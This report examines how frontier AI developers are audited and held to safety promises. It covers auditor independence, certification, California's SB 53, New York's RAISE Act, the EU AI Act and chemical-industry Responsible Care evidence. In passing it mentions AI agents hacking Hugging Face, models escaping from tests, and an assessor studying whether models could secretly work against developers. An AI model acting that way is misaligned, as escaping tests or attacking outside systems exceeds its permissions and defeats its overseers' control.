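Cooling-off periods require people to wait before they move between a developer and its auditor. Without them, an auditor might be lenient in the hope of a job at the developer, or an engineer who left the developer in March might assess their own hacking test in June. These periods are hard to apply because few people understand frontier models, and many of those who do have recently worked for a developer or still own shares in one. Brundage and colleagues would let recent employees do narrow technical tasks as subcontractors but not lead an audit. Lead auditors should hold no direct stake in the developer, and everyone else on the team should disclose theirs.

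Disclosure of fees lets readers judge how much income an assessor would lose if a client left. AEF-1, a standard for AI evaluators from the AI Evaluator Forum, requires evaluators to disclose financial dependence. Other fields treat a client as a threat to independence when it provides more than 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. An AI auditor might be unable to meet these limits. If its only clients were the six companies that signed the White House Accord, and all paid the same, each would provide about 17% of its fees. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the limit for AI may have to be higher, or that auditors could take on other work. But other work for the same developer would create a new conflict of interest. Short and colleagues cite research finding that auditors were more lenient when they had lucrative services to sell.

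Pooled payment removes the direct link between D's satisfaction and the auditor's income, but the auditor still has a reason to please D if D can choose who receives the money. Brundage and colleagues list possible sources of money, including a levy on the industry, a fund run by a regulator, insurers, and businesses that use AI in high-stakes work. Insurers have a particular reason to want accurate audits, because they lose money when they underestimate a risk. Brundage and colleagues do not recommend any one arrangement, since there is little evidence beyond Gujarat, but they wanted progress towards alternatives by the end of 2026. Several of them work for organisations that evaluate AI developers, and would gain from more funding for audits.

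Re-audits have the strongest evidence of any safeguard, though only as part of the Gujarat package. How well they deter leniency depends on the penalty. Suppose a lenient report on D is worth $1 million in future fees to the assessor, and a second assessor repeats one audit in five and always detects a false report. Leniency then pays unless getting caught costs the first assessor more than $5 million. Refunding the fee would be far too small a penalty, but losing accreditation, and with it every client, might be enough. Real re-audits would miss some false reports, so the penalty would have to be higher still. The second assessor also needs the same access as the first, which D may resist because it means showing its secrets to more people.

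An "auditor of auditors" would combine several of these powers. Brundage and colleagues model it on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a private nonprofit that the United States created after the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron. A similar body for AI would set standards for auditors, inspect their work, accredit them, and fine or exclude those who break the rules. It could pay more than a government agency, which would help it hire experts. To keep the industry from capturing it, Brundage and colleagues want many of its board members to come from outside both AI development and auditing, and its funding to come from several sources. Several governments could share the power to appoint and remove board members.

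Such a body would need a law to give it real power, and passing one could take years. Until then, Brundage and colleagues want companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to pay for public reports on the quality of audits, including how often auditors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence. These reports could embarrass a careless auditor but could not stop it from working.

All of these safeguards depend on an auditor being able to report honestly without putting itself at serious risk. A small auditor might fear that D would sue if a critical report lowered D's share price. Brundage and colleagues suggest legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow established practice. The protection would have to be narrow, because broad protection might leave neither D nor the auditor liable when an audit missed a danger.

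### Who audits the companies that signed the Accord

Desai thinks the Accord's main gap is that it does not specify who may audit a developer. Desai wants auditors to meet minimum qualifications, disclose commercial ties before they start, and have their work independently reviewed. Technical evaluators understand how models behave and assurance professionals know how to test controls and evidence, but neither background qualifies a person to assess everything. Strict entry requirements could also shield Schellman, the audit firm Desai runs, from competitors. The evidence from Gujarat supports reviewing auditors' work more clearly than it supports requiring qualifications.

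Two signatories have already named outside assessors, and both choices show how hard independence is in practice. Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first "embedded evaluator", with access comparable to an employee's. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, and the two companies have had a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess, a condition Accenture would not meet. Anthropic acknowledges that standards for funding, access and reporting are unsettled, and it is discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money.

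OpenAI named four assessors in November 2026, and linked the arrangement to its commitments under the Accord. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks:

- Apollo Research will study whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.
- METR will assess alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward.
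- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will analyse models during training to help find and fix faults.

The first two come closest to the Accord's requirement to check whether controls work as intended. Goodfire will publish findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, so its role is closer to a consultant's than an auditor's. Using several assessors makes OpenAI less dependent on one opinion, though OpenAI chose all four.

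*Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (Eastland, 2026) reports that the Trump administration had been wary of many safety evaluators because of their ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters generally favour slower AI development. An evaluator with such views might judge D too harshly, while one that hopes to sell D consulting might be too lenient. Repeating the hacking test would expose either error but would not settle a disagreement about how much risk is acceptable.

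Assessors also depend on what a developer's staff are willing to tell them. OpenAI dismissed three employees in autumn 2026, saying that they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to a CNBC story carried in Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, an engineer at D who knew about an untested model might hesitate to mention it to an auditor after seeing colleagues lose their jobs. D could reduce that fear by guaranteeing in the audit contract that staff may speak to the auditor in private without being punished for it.

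## Deciding what follows when a developer falls short

Even if an honest assessor reports that D gave its staff three untested models, D may face no consequences. The outcome depends on who learns of the finding, who has the authority to act on it, and how much they can do.

When a developer falls short under a principles-based assessment, its rating falls. If the assessor publishes the rating, anyone can see the change, but nobody has to act on it. Some schemes do not rate participants at all. The UN Global Compact, a widely adopted set of principles for business, asks participants for a yearly progress report but does not try to measure or enforce their conduct, as Gilbert, Rasche and Waddock explain in *Accountability in a Global Economy* (2011).

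If the assessor is a certification auditor, somebody has to act, but few people may hear about it. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the certification body suspends the certificate of a firm that persistently or seriously fails to meet the requirements, usually for no more than six months. If D still hasn't fixed the problem, the body withdraws the certificate or narrows its scope to exclude the part that fails. With a narrower scope, D could keep a certificate for two of its three sites, and a customer who saw only the logo would notice no change. Certification can be more public. Gilbert and colleagues contrast two schemes for factory labour conditions: the Fair Labor Association, which publishes its monitoring results, and SA8000, which does not.

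### Accountability in 50 standards

Schönherr, Vogel-Pöschl and colleagues, in *Accountability by design?*, reviewed 50 international standards for corporate responsibility. They looked for seven mechanisms that could help hold a firm to its commitments:

- guidance on how to implement the standard
- specific metrics
- a fixed list of issues to address
- fixed criteria for evaluating the firm
- verification
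- benchmarking, for example against other firms
- certification

Two researchers separately scored each standard from 1 to 5 on every mechanism and then discussed their differences. For verification, a standard got 1 if it had none, 2 if firms checked themselves, and 5 if it required an outside audit.

| Type of standard | Number | Example | Average score | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
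| Certification | 14 | SA8000 | 3.28 | 1.71–4.43 |
| Reporting | 5 | Global Reporting Initiative | 3.20 | 2.14–4.00 |
| Process | 18 | ISO 26000, guidance on social responsibility | 2.60 | 1.71–4.29 |
| Principle-based | 13 | UN Global Compact | 2.12 | 1.29–2.86 |

The averages combine all seven mechanisms. Schönherr and colleagues do not break them down further, so the review does not show, for instance, how often principle-based standards provide for outside verification. The types' scores overlap, since the weakest certification standard scored below the average principle-based one, although no principle-based standard reached the certification average.

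Certification standards have a built-in advantage because certification is one of the seven mechanisms. But this explains at most about half of their 1.16-point lead. Even if every certification standard scored 5 for certification and every principle-based standard scored 1, the difference would contribute only 4/7 of a point, or 0.57, to the gap.

Schönherr and colleagues explain the pattern mainly by each standard's purpose. They found that the mechanisms fall into three groups. Fixed criteria, verification and certification make firms comparable; metrics and a fixed list of issues make performance measurable; and guidance makes a standard easier to implement. Almost half of the standards did very well on one of these aims, but only two standards did very well on two aims and none did on all three, so designers may have to choose among them. The type of designer mattered less. Nonprofits'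 standards averaged 3.20 and businesses' 2.64, but the differences between types of designer were small enough to be due to chance.

The researchers scored what the documents provide for and did not measure whether firms behaved better. Some individual standards also received puzzling scores. Certification is supposed to increase comparability, yet ISO 26000, which awards no certificates, scored 0.96 out of 1 on it. Responsible Care, which the review classes as a certification standard, scored only 0.28, below the AA1000 principles' 0.50.

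A low score is not always a fault in a standard. Among the standards scored, SA8000 came highest and the International Labour Organization's declaration on fundamental rights at work came lowest, though both cover labour. Schönherr and colleagues think the declaration might encourage more reflection, since detailed standards can lead firms to tick boxes, and that softer standards have merits where an issue is new or contested. Those merits do not justify letting D skip its hacking test altogether without consequences.

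### From a low rating to a fine

The consequences D might face depend on different people, and each works only under certain conditions:

| Consequence | Who decides | When it would hurt D |
|---|---|---|
| Low published rating | The rater | Customers, investors or staff read it and care |
| Expulsion from an industry association | The other members | Membership brings D business or influence |
| Loss of a certificate | The certification body | Contracts or laws require the certificate |
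| Lost contracts | Customers | Customers learn of the failure and can buy elsewhere |
| Higher insurance premiums | The insurer | D needs the insurance and the insurer sees the findings |
| Damages | A court, after a victim sues | Somebody suffers harm and can trace it to D |
| Fine | A regulator or court | A law covers the failure and somebody can prove it |

Several of these penalties also hurt those who impose them. An association that expels D loses its fees, which helps explain why the chemical industry's association was long reluctant to expel anyone under Responsible Care. A certification body loses a client. A customer has to find another supplier, which is harder in some industries than in others. Most major clothing brands require certificates from their suppliers, according to Gilbert and colleagues, and a brand can usually replace one factory with another. But if only two other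 developers sell models as good as D's, a customer may accept D's explanation rather than switch.

An insurer is in a better position, because it has a commercial reason to charge a developer more if the developer has become riskier. But insurers set prices using past claims, and they have few claims from which to estimate the chance that an untested model causes a disaster.

Courts award damages only after someone has been harmed. If D's three untested models never leave its servers, there is no victim to bring a lawsuit, and D learns that it can skip the test without consequences. The threat of a lawsuit can also discourage D from looking for problems, since an assessor's report may become evidence against it. A scheme can reduce this incentive by treating failures that D reports itself more leniently than those someone else discovers, and by punishing concealment most severely.

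### How nuclear operators made ratings count

A rating can have serious consequences without a certificate if the right people see it. American nuclear plant operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. Teams that include engineers from other companies visit each plant about every two years and watch its staff at work. INPO then rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5.

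INPO does not make its plant ratings public, but chief executives learn one another's ratings at a yearly meeting, so the head of a badly run plant has to face competitors who know about it. The insurer that the operators jointly own considers the ratings when setting premiums. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can shut a plant down, has access to INPO's evaluations.

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how much the regulator matters. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years with little effect. In March 1987 the regulator ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the company a harsh letter blaming its top management, and early in 1988 the chairman and the president both left. Peer pressure probably hastened their departure, but only after the shutdown had stopped the plant from earning money.

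A failure at one AI developer can harm all of them, which is one of the conditions that made INPO possible. After OpenAI's models hacked the software platform Hugging Face in July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission opened an investigation of the whole industry (Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*). But most electricity companies had regional monopolies when they founded INPO, so they lost little by showing one another their weaknesses. D would lose more because AI developers compete for the same customers. No American regulator can close D over a bad rating the way the nuclear regulator can close a plant.

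### Laws that require developers to follow their own frameworks

A law can make a developer's voluntary promise binding without specifying what the developer must promise. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, largely works this way. It applies most fully to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained a model with over 10^26 computing operations. According to Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements For Developers*, such a developer must "write, implement, comply with, and publish" a safety framework.

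The framework must describe, among other things, how the developer sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, uses outside assessors and manages risks from its own use of its models. The developer chooses the thresholds, so D can be held to its promise about hacking tests because it made that promise, while a competitor that made a weaker promise can be held only to that. D can also weaken its promise, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

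A developer that does not follow its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. The bill originally set the maximum at $10 million. Another analysis for the Legislature lists this cut and other changes, including an exception for misleading statements made reasonably and in good faith.

Suppose D has $2 billion in yearly revenue and a court treats each of the three untested models as a separate violation. The maximum penalty is then $3 million, or 0.15% of revenue. If using the models a month early was worth $10 million to D, D would profit from breaking the promise even if it was certain to get caught.

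D might not get caught. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), only the attorney general can sue a developer for breaking its framework, and the attorney general first has to find out. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger, but a skipped test is not in itself such an incident. D must also send that office regular summaries of the risks from its own use of its models, but these are confidential. A certification auditor who noticed the missing tests would normally have to keep that confidential too. An employee is the most likely person to report them, and SB 53 protects certain employees who report serious risks. An earlier version of the bill also protected contractors.

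New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and uses the same thresholds for size and computing power. Developers will have 72 hours to report a critical incident, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the largest developers. Penalties go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*, from the New York Governor's Office, lists missing reports and false statements as the violations that lead to a penalty. It does not list a developer breaking its own framework, but the Act requires large developers to put their frameworks into practice, so D would be unwise to rely on the omission.

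New York is preparing to enforce the law from the start. Large developers must register through an online portal by 1 January, and the attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit in November 2026, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. An Illinois law that takes effect at the same time also requires independent audits of compliance, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. Such audits could fill the largest gap in the California law, which is that nobody outside D routinely checks whether D followed its framework.

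### Misleading safety claims

Older consumer protection laws can also apply when a developer misdescribes its practices. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that the company's promises about safety and security were deceptive, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replies that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major developer has found, and that it has worked openly to address the problem.

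IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes the state's two claims. The first is that OpenAI broke the law against unfair competition, which covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. The second is that its testing was a public nuisance, meaning it endangered a considerable number of people. California wants the court to order changes, make OpenAI give up profits from the alleged misconduct, and impose a penalty of $2,500 for each violation. The total penalty would depend on whether the court counts a misleading web page, for example, as one violation or as one for every customer it misled. No court has ruled on either claim.

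Court orders could matter more than the money. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that a judge could require better monitoring of AI agents, and that the pretrial exchange of evidence might produce a fuller account of what happened. A settlement could prevent both. Florida has asked a court to stop OpenAI from continuing work on frontier models without third-party oversight, among other conditions, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. If courts grant such requests, a developer that avoided outside assessment could face an assessor it did not choose.

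Laws against deception can discourage developers from committing to precise criteria. D's promise to test every model before internal use is easy to prove false with an access log. A competitor that promises only to "take security seriously" is much safer in court. D's lawyers might therefore advise it to make the promise vaguer. SB 53 limits this vagueness a little by listing subjects that a framework has to cover.

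### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

The European Union's AI Act gives providers of the most capable general-purpose models duties that apply whatever the providers have promised. Article 55 requires them to assess and reduce risks, document their safety tests and report serious incidents, as KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* explains. A voluntary code of practice describes how to meet these duties, but a provider that does not sign it must still meet them and find another way to show that it does.

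The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with €2 billion in revenue could be fined up to €60 million, far more than D would risk under the California law in the example above.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both signed the code and may soon find out how the European Commission interprets the Act. In October 2026, the Commission asked them about incidents in which their models escaped from tests, and it received their replies on 24 November. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed sources who say the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies as early as December, though the decision could slip to January. The Commission has confirmed only that it sent requests for information and is assessing the answers. It has not fined either company over the incidents.

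The companies might argue that the Act does not apply because it exempts some research and the models were still in testing. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* accepted part of this argument, saying that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing but that they do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Bloomberg's sources suggest a broader view, in which the escapes could be evidence of poor risk assessment during research. The difference matters for a promise like D's because, on the official's reading, the Act might apply to an untested internal model only after it had escaped, too late for the hacking test to help.

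### Protection from liability in return for private oversight

All of these laws threaten developers with a loss. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes to offer them something as well. The scheme would work as follows:

1. A government commission licenses private bodies that have technical expertise and are independent of the industry.
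2. A developer can choose one of these bodies and apply for a certificate. The body sets safety and security standards and audits the developer every year.
3. As long as the developer is certified, people harmed by a user's misuse of its models cannot sue it in tort, the branch of law under which victims claim compensation for wrongful harm.
4. The protection does not cover a developer that was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, and the private body can withdraw it for non-compliance.
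5. The commission audits the private bodies too, and can revoke the licence of one that ignores its clients' failures.

Ball defends the protection by comparing AI to electricity or the telephone. If a fraudster cheats people by phone, the victims cannot sue the phone company. Ball argues that intelligence has so many uses that a developer could foresee almost any misuse, and so might be liable for almost anything. Without such a scheme, Ball adds, judges and juries with no particular expertise would write the first real safety standards, in whatever order the cases arrived.

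The obvious drawback is that victims may go uncompensated. If a criminal uses D's model to shut down a hospital's computers, the hospital could sue the criminal, who may be impossible to find, but not D. As a compromise, Ball suggests that the full protection could stop at a certain level of damage, such as $500 million, or that the law could only presume that a certified developer took reasonable care and let the victim try to prove otherwise.

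The protection would not cover harm from D's own use of its models. If an untested model escaped from D's servers and attacked the hospital, the hospital could still sue. But the private body could require the hacking test as a condition of the certificate. If D then skipped the test, it would risk losing its protection against every lawsuit over misuse. That risk would probably worry D more than a $1 million penalty.

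The main objection is that private bodies competing for developers' business would lower their standards to win it, much as auditors may go easy on the firms that hire them. Schönherr and colleagues suggest that researchers who suspect such a "race to the bottom" should look at how many standards compete in an industry as well as who writes them. Ball wants several bodies because competition would keep costs down and encourage better methods of oversight.

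Under Ball's safeguard, if the commission revokes a body's licence, all of its clients lose their protection, including those that did nothing wrong. This would give developers a reason to avoid a body known to be lenient.

How strong a reason D has to avoid a lenient body depends on the numbers. Suppose a lenient body would save D $10 million a year, and losing the protection would cost D $100 million. D should avoid the lenient body only if choosing it raises the yearly chance of losing the protection by more than 10 percentage points. Ball intends revocation only for serious misconduct, so the real increase could easily be smaller. The threat of revocation also becomes less believable as a body grows. If one body certified most of the industry, revoking its licence would expose nearly every large developer to lawsuits at once, so the commission might hesitate. Re-audits like those in Gujarat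 could reveal leniency before anything went wrong.

California's legislature considered a similar exchange in SB 813 but removed most of the legal protection. In March 2025, the bill offered civil immunity for harm caused by models that a private body had certified, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). By May, it offered only a presumption of reasonable care that a victim could rebut, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). A committee held that version back later that month.

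The governor signed a much-changed version of SB 813 on 9 September 2026. Audits under it are voluntary. If someone sues a developer over harm from a model, having had an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, the meaning of this phrase is unclear, but courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. A developer cannot know in advance how much an audit would help, so the law gives it much less reason to volunteer than Ball's proposal would.

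The law creates a class of state-approved auditors called independent verification organisations. The state has until May 2027 to publish the criteria for approval, so developers will have to wait before they can hire one. BSA, a trade association for software companies, opposed the bill partly because it thought the bill had too few safeguards to ensure that these organisations would be competent and credible.

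A companion law, AB 1405, allows sanctions against auditors. From 2029, anyone who audits an AI system's controls for compliance with California law must register with the state. An auditor that breaks the rules can lose its registration and therefore the right to do these audits. The state can also refer the case to the attorney general.

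## What chemical firms did before and after certification became compulsory

Responsible Care, the programme of American chemical manufacturers, has used both models. It began with general principles and self-ratings, and from 2005 it also required every member to obtain a certificate from an outside auditor. Economists have compared members with other chemical firms in both periods, which gives some idea of what certification added.

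### From self-ratings to certificates

In the 1980s, chemical companies learned that the public judged them as a group. A leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, and between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. Von Knebel's *Responsible Care & Security Code (ACC)*, a case study written to inform AI standards, describes a survey that Dow's Canadian company conducted of people at different distances from its plants. Those within six kilometres had opinions about Dow itself, while those further away judged Dow by the industry's reputation, so most people would not have noticed even if Dow had run its plants perfectly.

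Canada's chemical trade association started Responsible Care, and its American counterpart, now called the American Chemistry Council, made the programme a condition of membership at the end of the 1980s. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), list the programme's ten guiding principles, which include responding to local communities' concerns and reporting hazards promptly. Six codes turned the principles into more than 100 management practices. The codes prescribed activities but let each firm decide what results to aim for. For example, one code required an "ongoing reduction" of waste without specifying how much, so a firm could have met it by using less paper in its offices.

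Members rated their own progress every year on a scale with six levels, which von Knebel lists:

1. The firm has not started.
2. It is reviewing what it already does.
3. It is drawing up plans.
4. It is carrying out those plans.
5. It has the required practices in operation.
6. It is going back over those practices to see whether they still suit.

The chief executive signed the result and sent it to the association. No outsider had to check it, and a firm could reach the top of the scale without reducing its pollution. The association's policy was to expel firms that persistently ignored the programme, but in practice it offered help to slow members. One of its board members called this a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association was lenient partly because competition law often limits how far firms in an industry may punish one another.

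In 1992, campaigners from the Public Interest Research Group tested how seriously members took the programme by telephoning 192 member facilities with nine questions about policies that the programme required them to make public. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) reports that 58% responded and that 17% of those, or about 19 facilities, answered all nine questions. When the group repeated the exercise in 1998, only a quarter of facilities were willing and able to give the information.

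By then the association had introduced peer verification. From 1996, people from other chemical companies could review a member's management system at its headquarters and plants. About 60% of members took part. The reviewers did not check whether the member was breaking the law, and the results were not routinely made public.

The association approved compulsory certification in 2002 and set the deadlines in 2003. Members had to obtain certificates from 2005 onwards, complete the first round by the end of 2007 and renew every three years. They could choose between the programme's own standard for management systems and a version combined with ISO 14001, the international standard for environmental management. Auditors visited only some plants. A company with 26 to 40 sites had to have at least six verified, and one with more than 40 had to have at least eight verified.

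The association could now remove members that failed to obtain a certificate. But firms chose their own auditors, which could encourage leniency, and by the early 2000s the association had not expelled any members for non-compliance. Von Knebel points out that this could mean either that the programme lacked effective enforcement or that every member complied. The unanswered telephone questions make full compliance hard to believe.

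### Selection effects

A difference between members and non-members of a safety scheme can come from who joins rather than from what the scheme does. This is called a selection effect. Suppose half of all AI developers join a scheme, and the members then have twice as many security incidents as the rest. The scheme may have made them careless, or the developers with the most incidents may have joined because they needed a better reputation, and would have had even more incidents outside it. Selection can also make a scheme look effective even if it changes nothing, when only careful developers join because membership requires little extra work from them.

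The chemical firms that joined the programme differed greatly from those that did not. King and Lenox found that in 1990 members were larger and better known than other chemical firms, and polluted more than other firms of the same size in the same line of business. Simply comparing members with non-members would therefore make the programme look worse than it was. Researchers have three main ways to deal with this, each with a weakness.

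One method, called fixed effects, compares each firm with itself over time. Old plants that have always made a firm dirty therefore don't distort the result. But only firms that join or leave a programme during the study provide evidence of its effect, and there may be few of them.

Another method is to find an instrument, something that influences whether a firm joins but has no other influence on the outcome. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger give an example in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* If local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, membership then costs Dow less, so the company is more likely to join. If it does, its plant in Louisiana becomes a member for reasons unrelated to Louisiana. Researchers can use such cases to estimate how membership affects a plant. The method fails if Dow applies what it learned in New Jersey to Louisiana, because the plant there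 would then become cleaner even without the programme.

The last method is difference-in-differences, which is useful when a programme changes its rules. Researchers take the change among members and subtract the change among non-members over the same years. This removes the effects of permanent differences between the groups and of events that affected both equally, such as a recession. It assumes that the two groups would have changed in parallel without the new rules.

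### Pollution in the years of self-rating

King and Lenox used the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal register to which American factories must report their releases of toxic chemicals. Their data cover 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. Members owned roughly a third of the facilities. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, predicted each facility's emissions from its size and line of business, and scored the facility by how far its actual emissions were above or below the prediction. King and Lenox then tested whether members improved their scores faster than non-members.

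Members improved more slowly than non-members, by 0.045 points a year. This gap was about a ninth of the standard deviation of firms' yearly changes, and had a standard error of 0.014. The standard error measures how far chance is likely to have moved an estimate, and the true value usually lies within two standard errors of it. With fixed effects the gap was 0.070, but the standard error rose to 0.040, so the true difference could have been zero. King and Lenox were therefore cautious about concluding that the programme did harm, but more confident that it had not made members improve faster.

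The whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half in these years. After 1990, non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by only about 2, perhaps because the programme drew campaigners' attention to the firms outside it. If so, some of the programme's benefit went to non-members, and comparing them with members would hide it.

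Gamper-Rabindran and Finger objected that this study's fixed-effects result depended on the few plants whose status changed, and that the researchers had estimated plants' sizes in earlier years partly from production figures that the plants reported badly. For example, a plant whose output had fallen by a fifth might report the ratio of its new output to its old as 0.8, 8 or 80.

Their own study covers 1988 to 2001 and uses instrumental variables, including the characteristics of a firm's other plants and whether the firm already belonged to the association before Responsible Care. In an early version, with 2,735 plants owned by 1,523 firms, membership did not reduce pollution per employee on average, and in several variants of the analysis it raised toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee by 7% to 9%. In the final version of 2013, with 3,278 plants and 1,759 firms, members' toxicity-weighted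 pollution was 15.9% higher than that of comparable non-members, a figure von Knebel also reports. Pollution across all the plants fell by about 4% a year, so the difference equals three to four years of that decline.

The estimate depends on the sample and the method, so 15.9% is approximate. But neither version found that membership made the average plant cleaner, and neither did King and Lenox, who used different methods.

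The reason a safety programme would make pollution worse is less clear. King and Lenox suggest that outsiders who cannot see inside a plant treat all members alike, so a dirty firm that joins faces less pressure and can do less to control its pollution. Li and Khanna (2018), in *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?*, found evidence consistent with this. Members had fewer planned inspections than non-members, and those inspections may have been more lenient. However, members' overall chance of being inspected was no lower, because inspectors also come for other reasons, such as complaints.

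### Accidents in the same years

The programme may have done better on accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, the same two researchers, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), studied 2,963 plants owned by 1,867 firms between 1988 and 2001. They counted 304 accidents that each killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital. However, members had more of these accidents, at 1.59 a year per 100 plants compared with 1.12 for non-members.

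The researchers' instrument for joining the programme was the share of a firm's toxic air emissions that fell under especially strict federal rules. A firm that has to cut these emissions anyway can join at little extra cost. But cutting emissions, for example by fitting a filter to a chimney, should not affect whether a worker falls off a ladder or a tank explodes. *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, a presentation of the results, estimates that member plants had 1.32 accidents a year per 100 plants with the programme and would have had 4.31 without it, a reduction of 69%.

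This estimate is uncertain and statistically significant only at the 10% level, a weaker standard than the usual 5%. The average effect across all plants was 1.8 fewer accidents per 100 plants a year, with a standard error of 1.1, so the true effect could be anything from about four fewer accidents to slightly more. The study found no clear effect on fatal accidents.

The correction for selection is also surprisingly large, implying that members would have had almost four times as many accidents as non-members if they had not joined. The model predicts that, without the programme, member plants would have had 6.70 accidents a year per 100 plants that involved chemical processes or breaches related to the programme's codes. That is more than the 4.31 it predicts for accidents of all kinds, which is impossible because the first group is part of the second. The study is better evidence that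 the programme may have reduced accidents than of how many it prevented.

Li and colleagues applied a similar method to the years from 1995 to 2010 and found no significant reduction in accidents among members. They suggest that the benefit may have been limited to the early years, or that other firms caught up. In a later appendix, Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2017) report results for 1995 to 2004 alone, the last decade before certification. The estimated effect is an increase in accidents among members, but it is also not statistically distinguishable from zero.

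If the early benefit was real, the most likely reason is that accidents are expensive for the firm itself. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran argue that firms can often improve safety cheaply by getting senior managers to pay attention, and that doing so lowers their insurance and liability costs. Workers also want to avoid injury. Reducing pollution often requires new equipment, and firms had less to gain from it because the law did not restrict several of the chemicals. On this view, a chief executive's signature can be enough to get a firm to do what is already in its interest, but not to pay for measures that mostly benefit others.

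### After 2005

In *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) tested whether compulsory certification reduced members' emissions. Using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, they compared changes in emissions at member plants with those at other American chemical plants, and used instrumental variables to address selection. They found no statistically discernible effect on average, under several different assumptions. In 2014, Li and colleagues had cited a preliminary version, which found a decline in emissions, as a reason not to give up on certification, but the final result does not support that argument.

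The matching study of accidents is Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*. It uses 10,315 yearly observations of 1,136 facilities, owned by 566 firms, between 1996 and 2010. The difference-in-differences estimate was statistically insignificant, with or without corrections for selection. The version from 2014 had a larger sample, of 445 member facilities and 1,015 others, and its counts show why the question is so hard to answer:

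| | 1995–2004 (before certification) | 2005–2010 (after) |
|---|---|---|
| **Accidents at member facilities** | 32, or 3.2 a year | 23, or 3.8 a year |
| **Accidents at other facilities** | 59, or 5.9 a year | 36, or 6.0 a year |

After certification became compulsory, member facilities had 0.6 more accidents a year than before and other facilities had 0.1 more, so the simple difference-in-differences is half an accident a year. Two or three more or fewer accidents over the whole period would change this estimate substantially. Member facilities had no accidents in 2004 or 2009.

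After allowing for earlier inspections, fines and other factors, Li and colleagues estimated that certification raised a facility's yearly chance of an accident by 0.09 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.27. The true effect could plausibly be anything from a fall of 0.44 points to a rise of 0.62. A member facility's average chance of an accident was 0.81% a year, so the result is compatible with certification having halved the accident rate or raised it by three quarters.

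In one version of the analysis, reported in the appendix, Li and colleagues use instruments to correct for selection, but the estimate is no more precise. Its standard error is 11 percentage points, many times the accident rate itself. On accident severity, certification was associated with about 0.04 fewer injuries per facility a year, with a standard error just as large.

Members did not pollute less than comparable firms while they rated themselves, and they did not visibly improve relative to other firms once auditors had to certify them. They may have had fewer accidents at first, but certification brought no detectable further reduction. There is reasonably good evidence against a large effect on pollution, but the evidence on accidents is too weak to rule out a large effect.

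### Why certification may have changed so little

Weak audits are an obvious possible explanation. The auditors certified management systems rather than reductions in pollution. At large companies, they saw only a minority of plants, which the companies chose. The firm that saved office paper could probably have obtained this kind of certificate easily. If this explanation is right, we can learn little from the studies about what strict auditors who took their own measurements could achieve.

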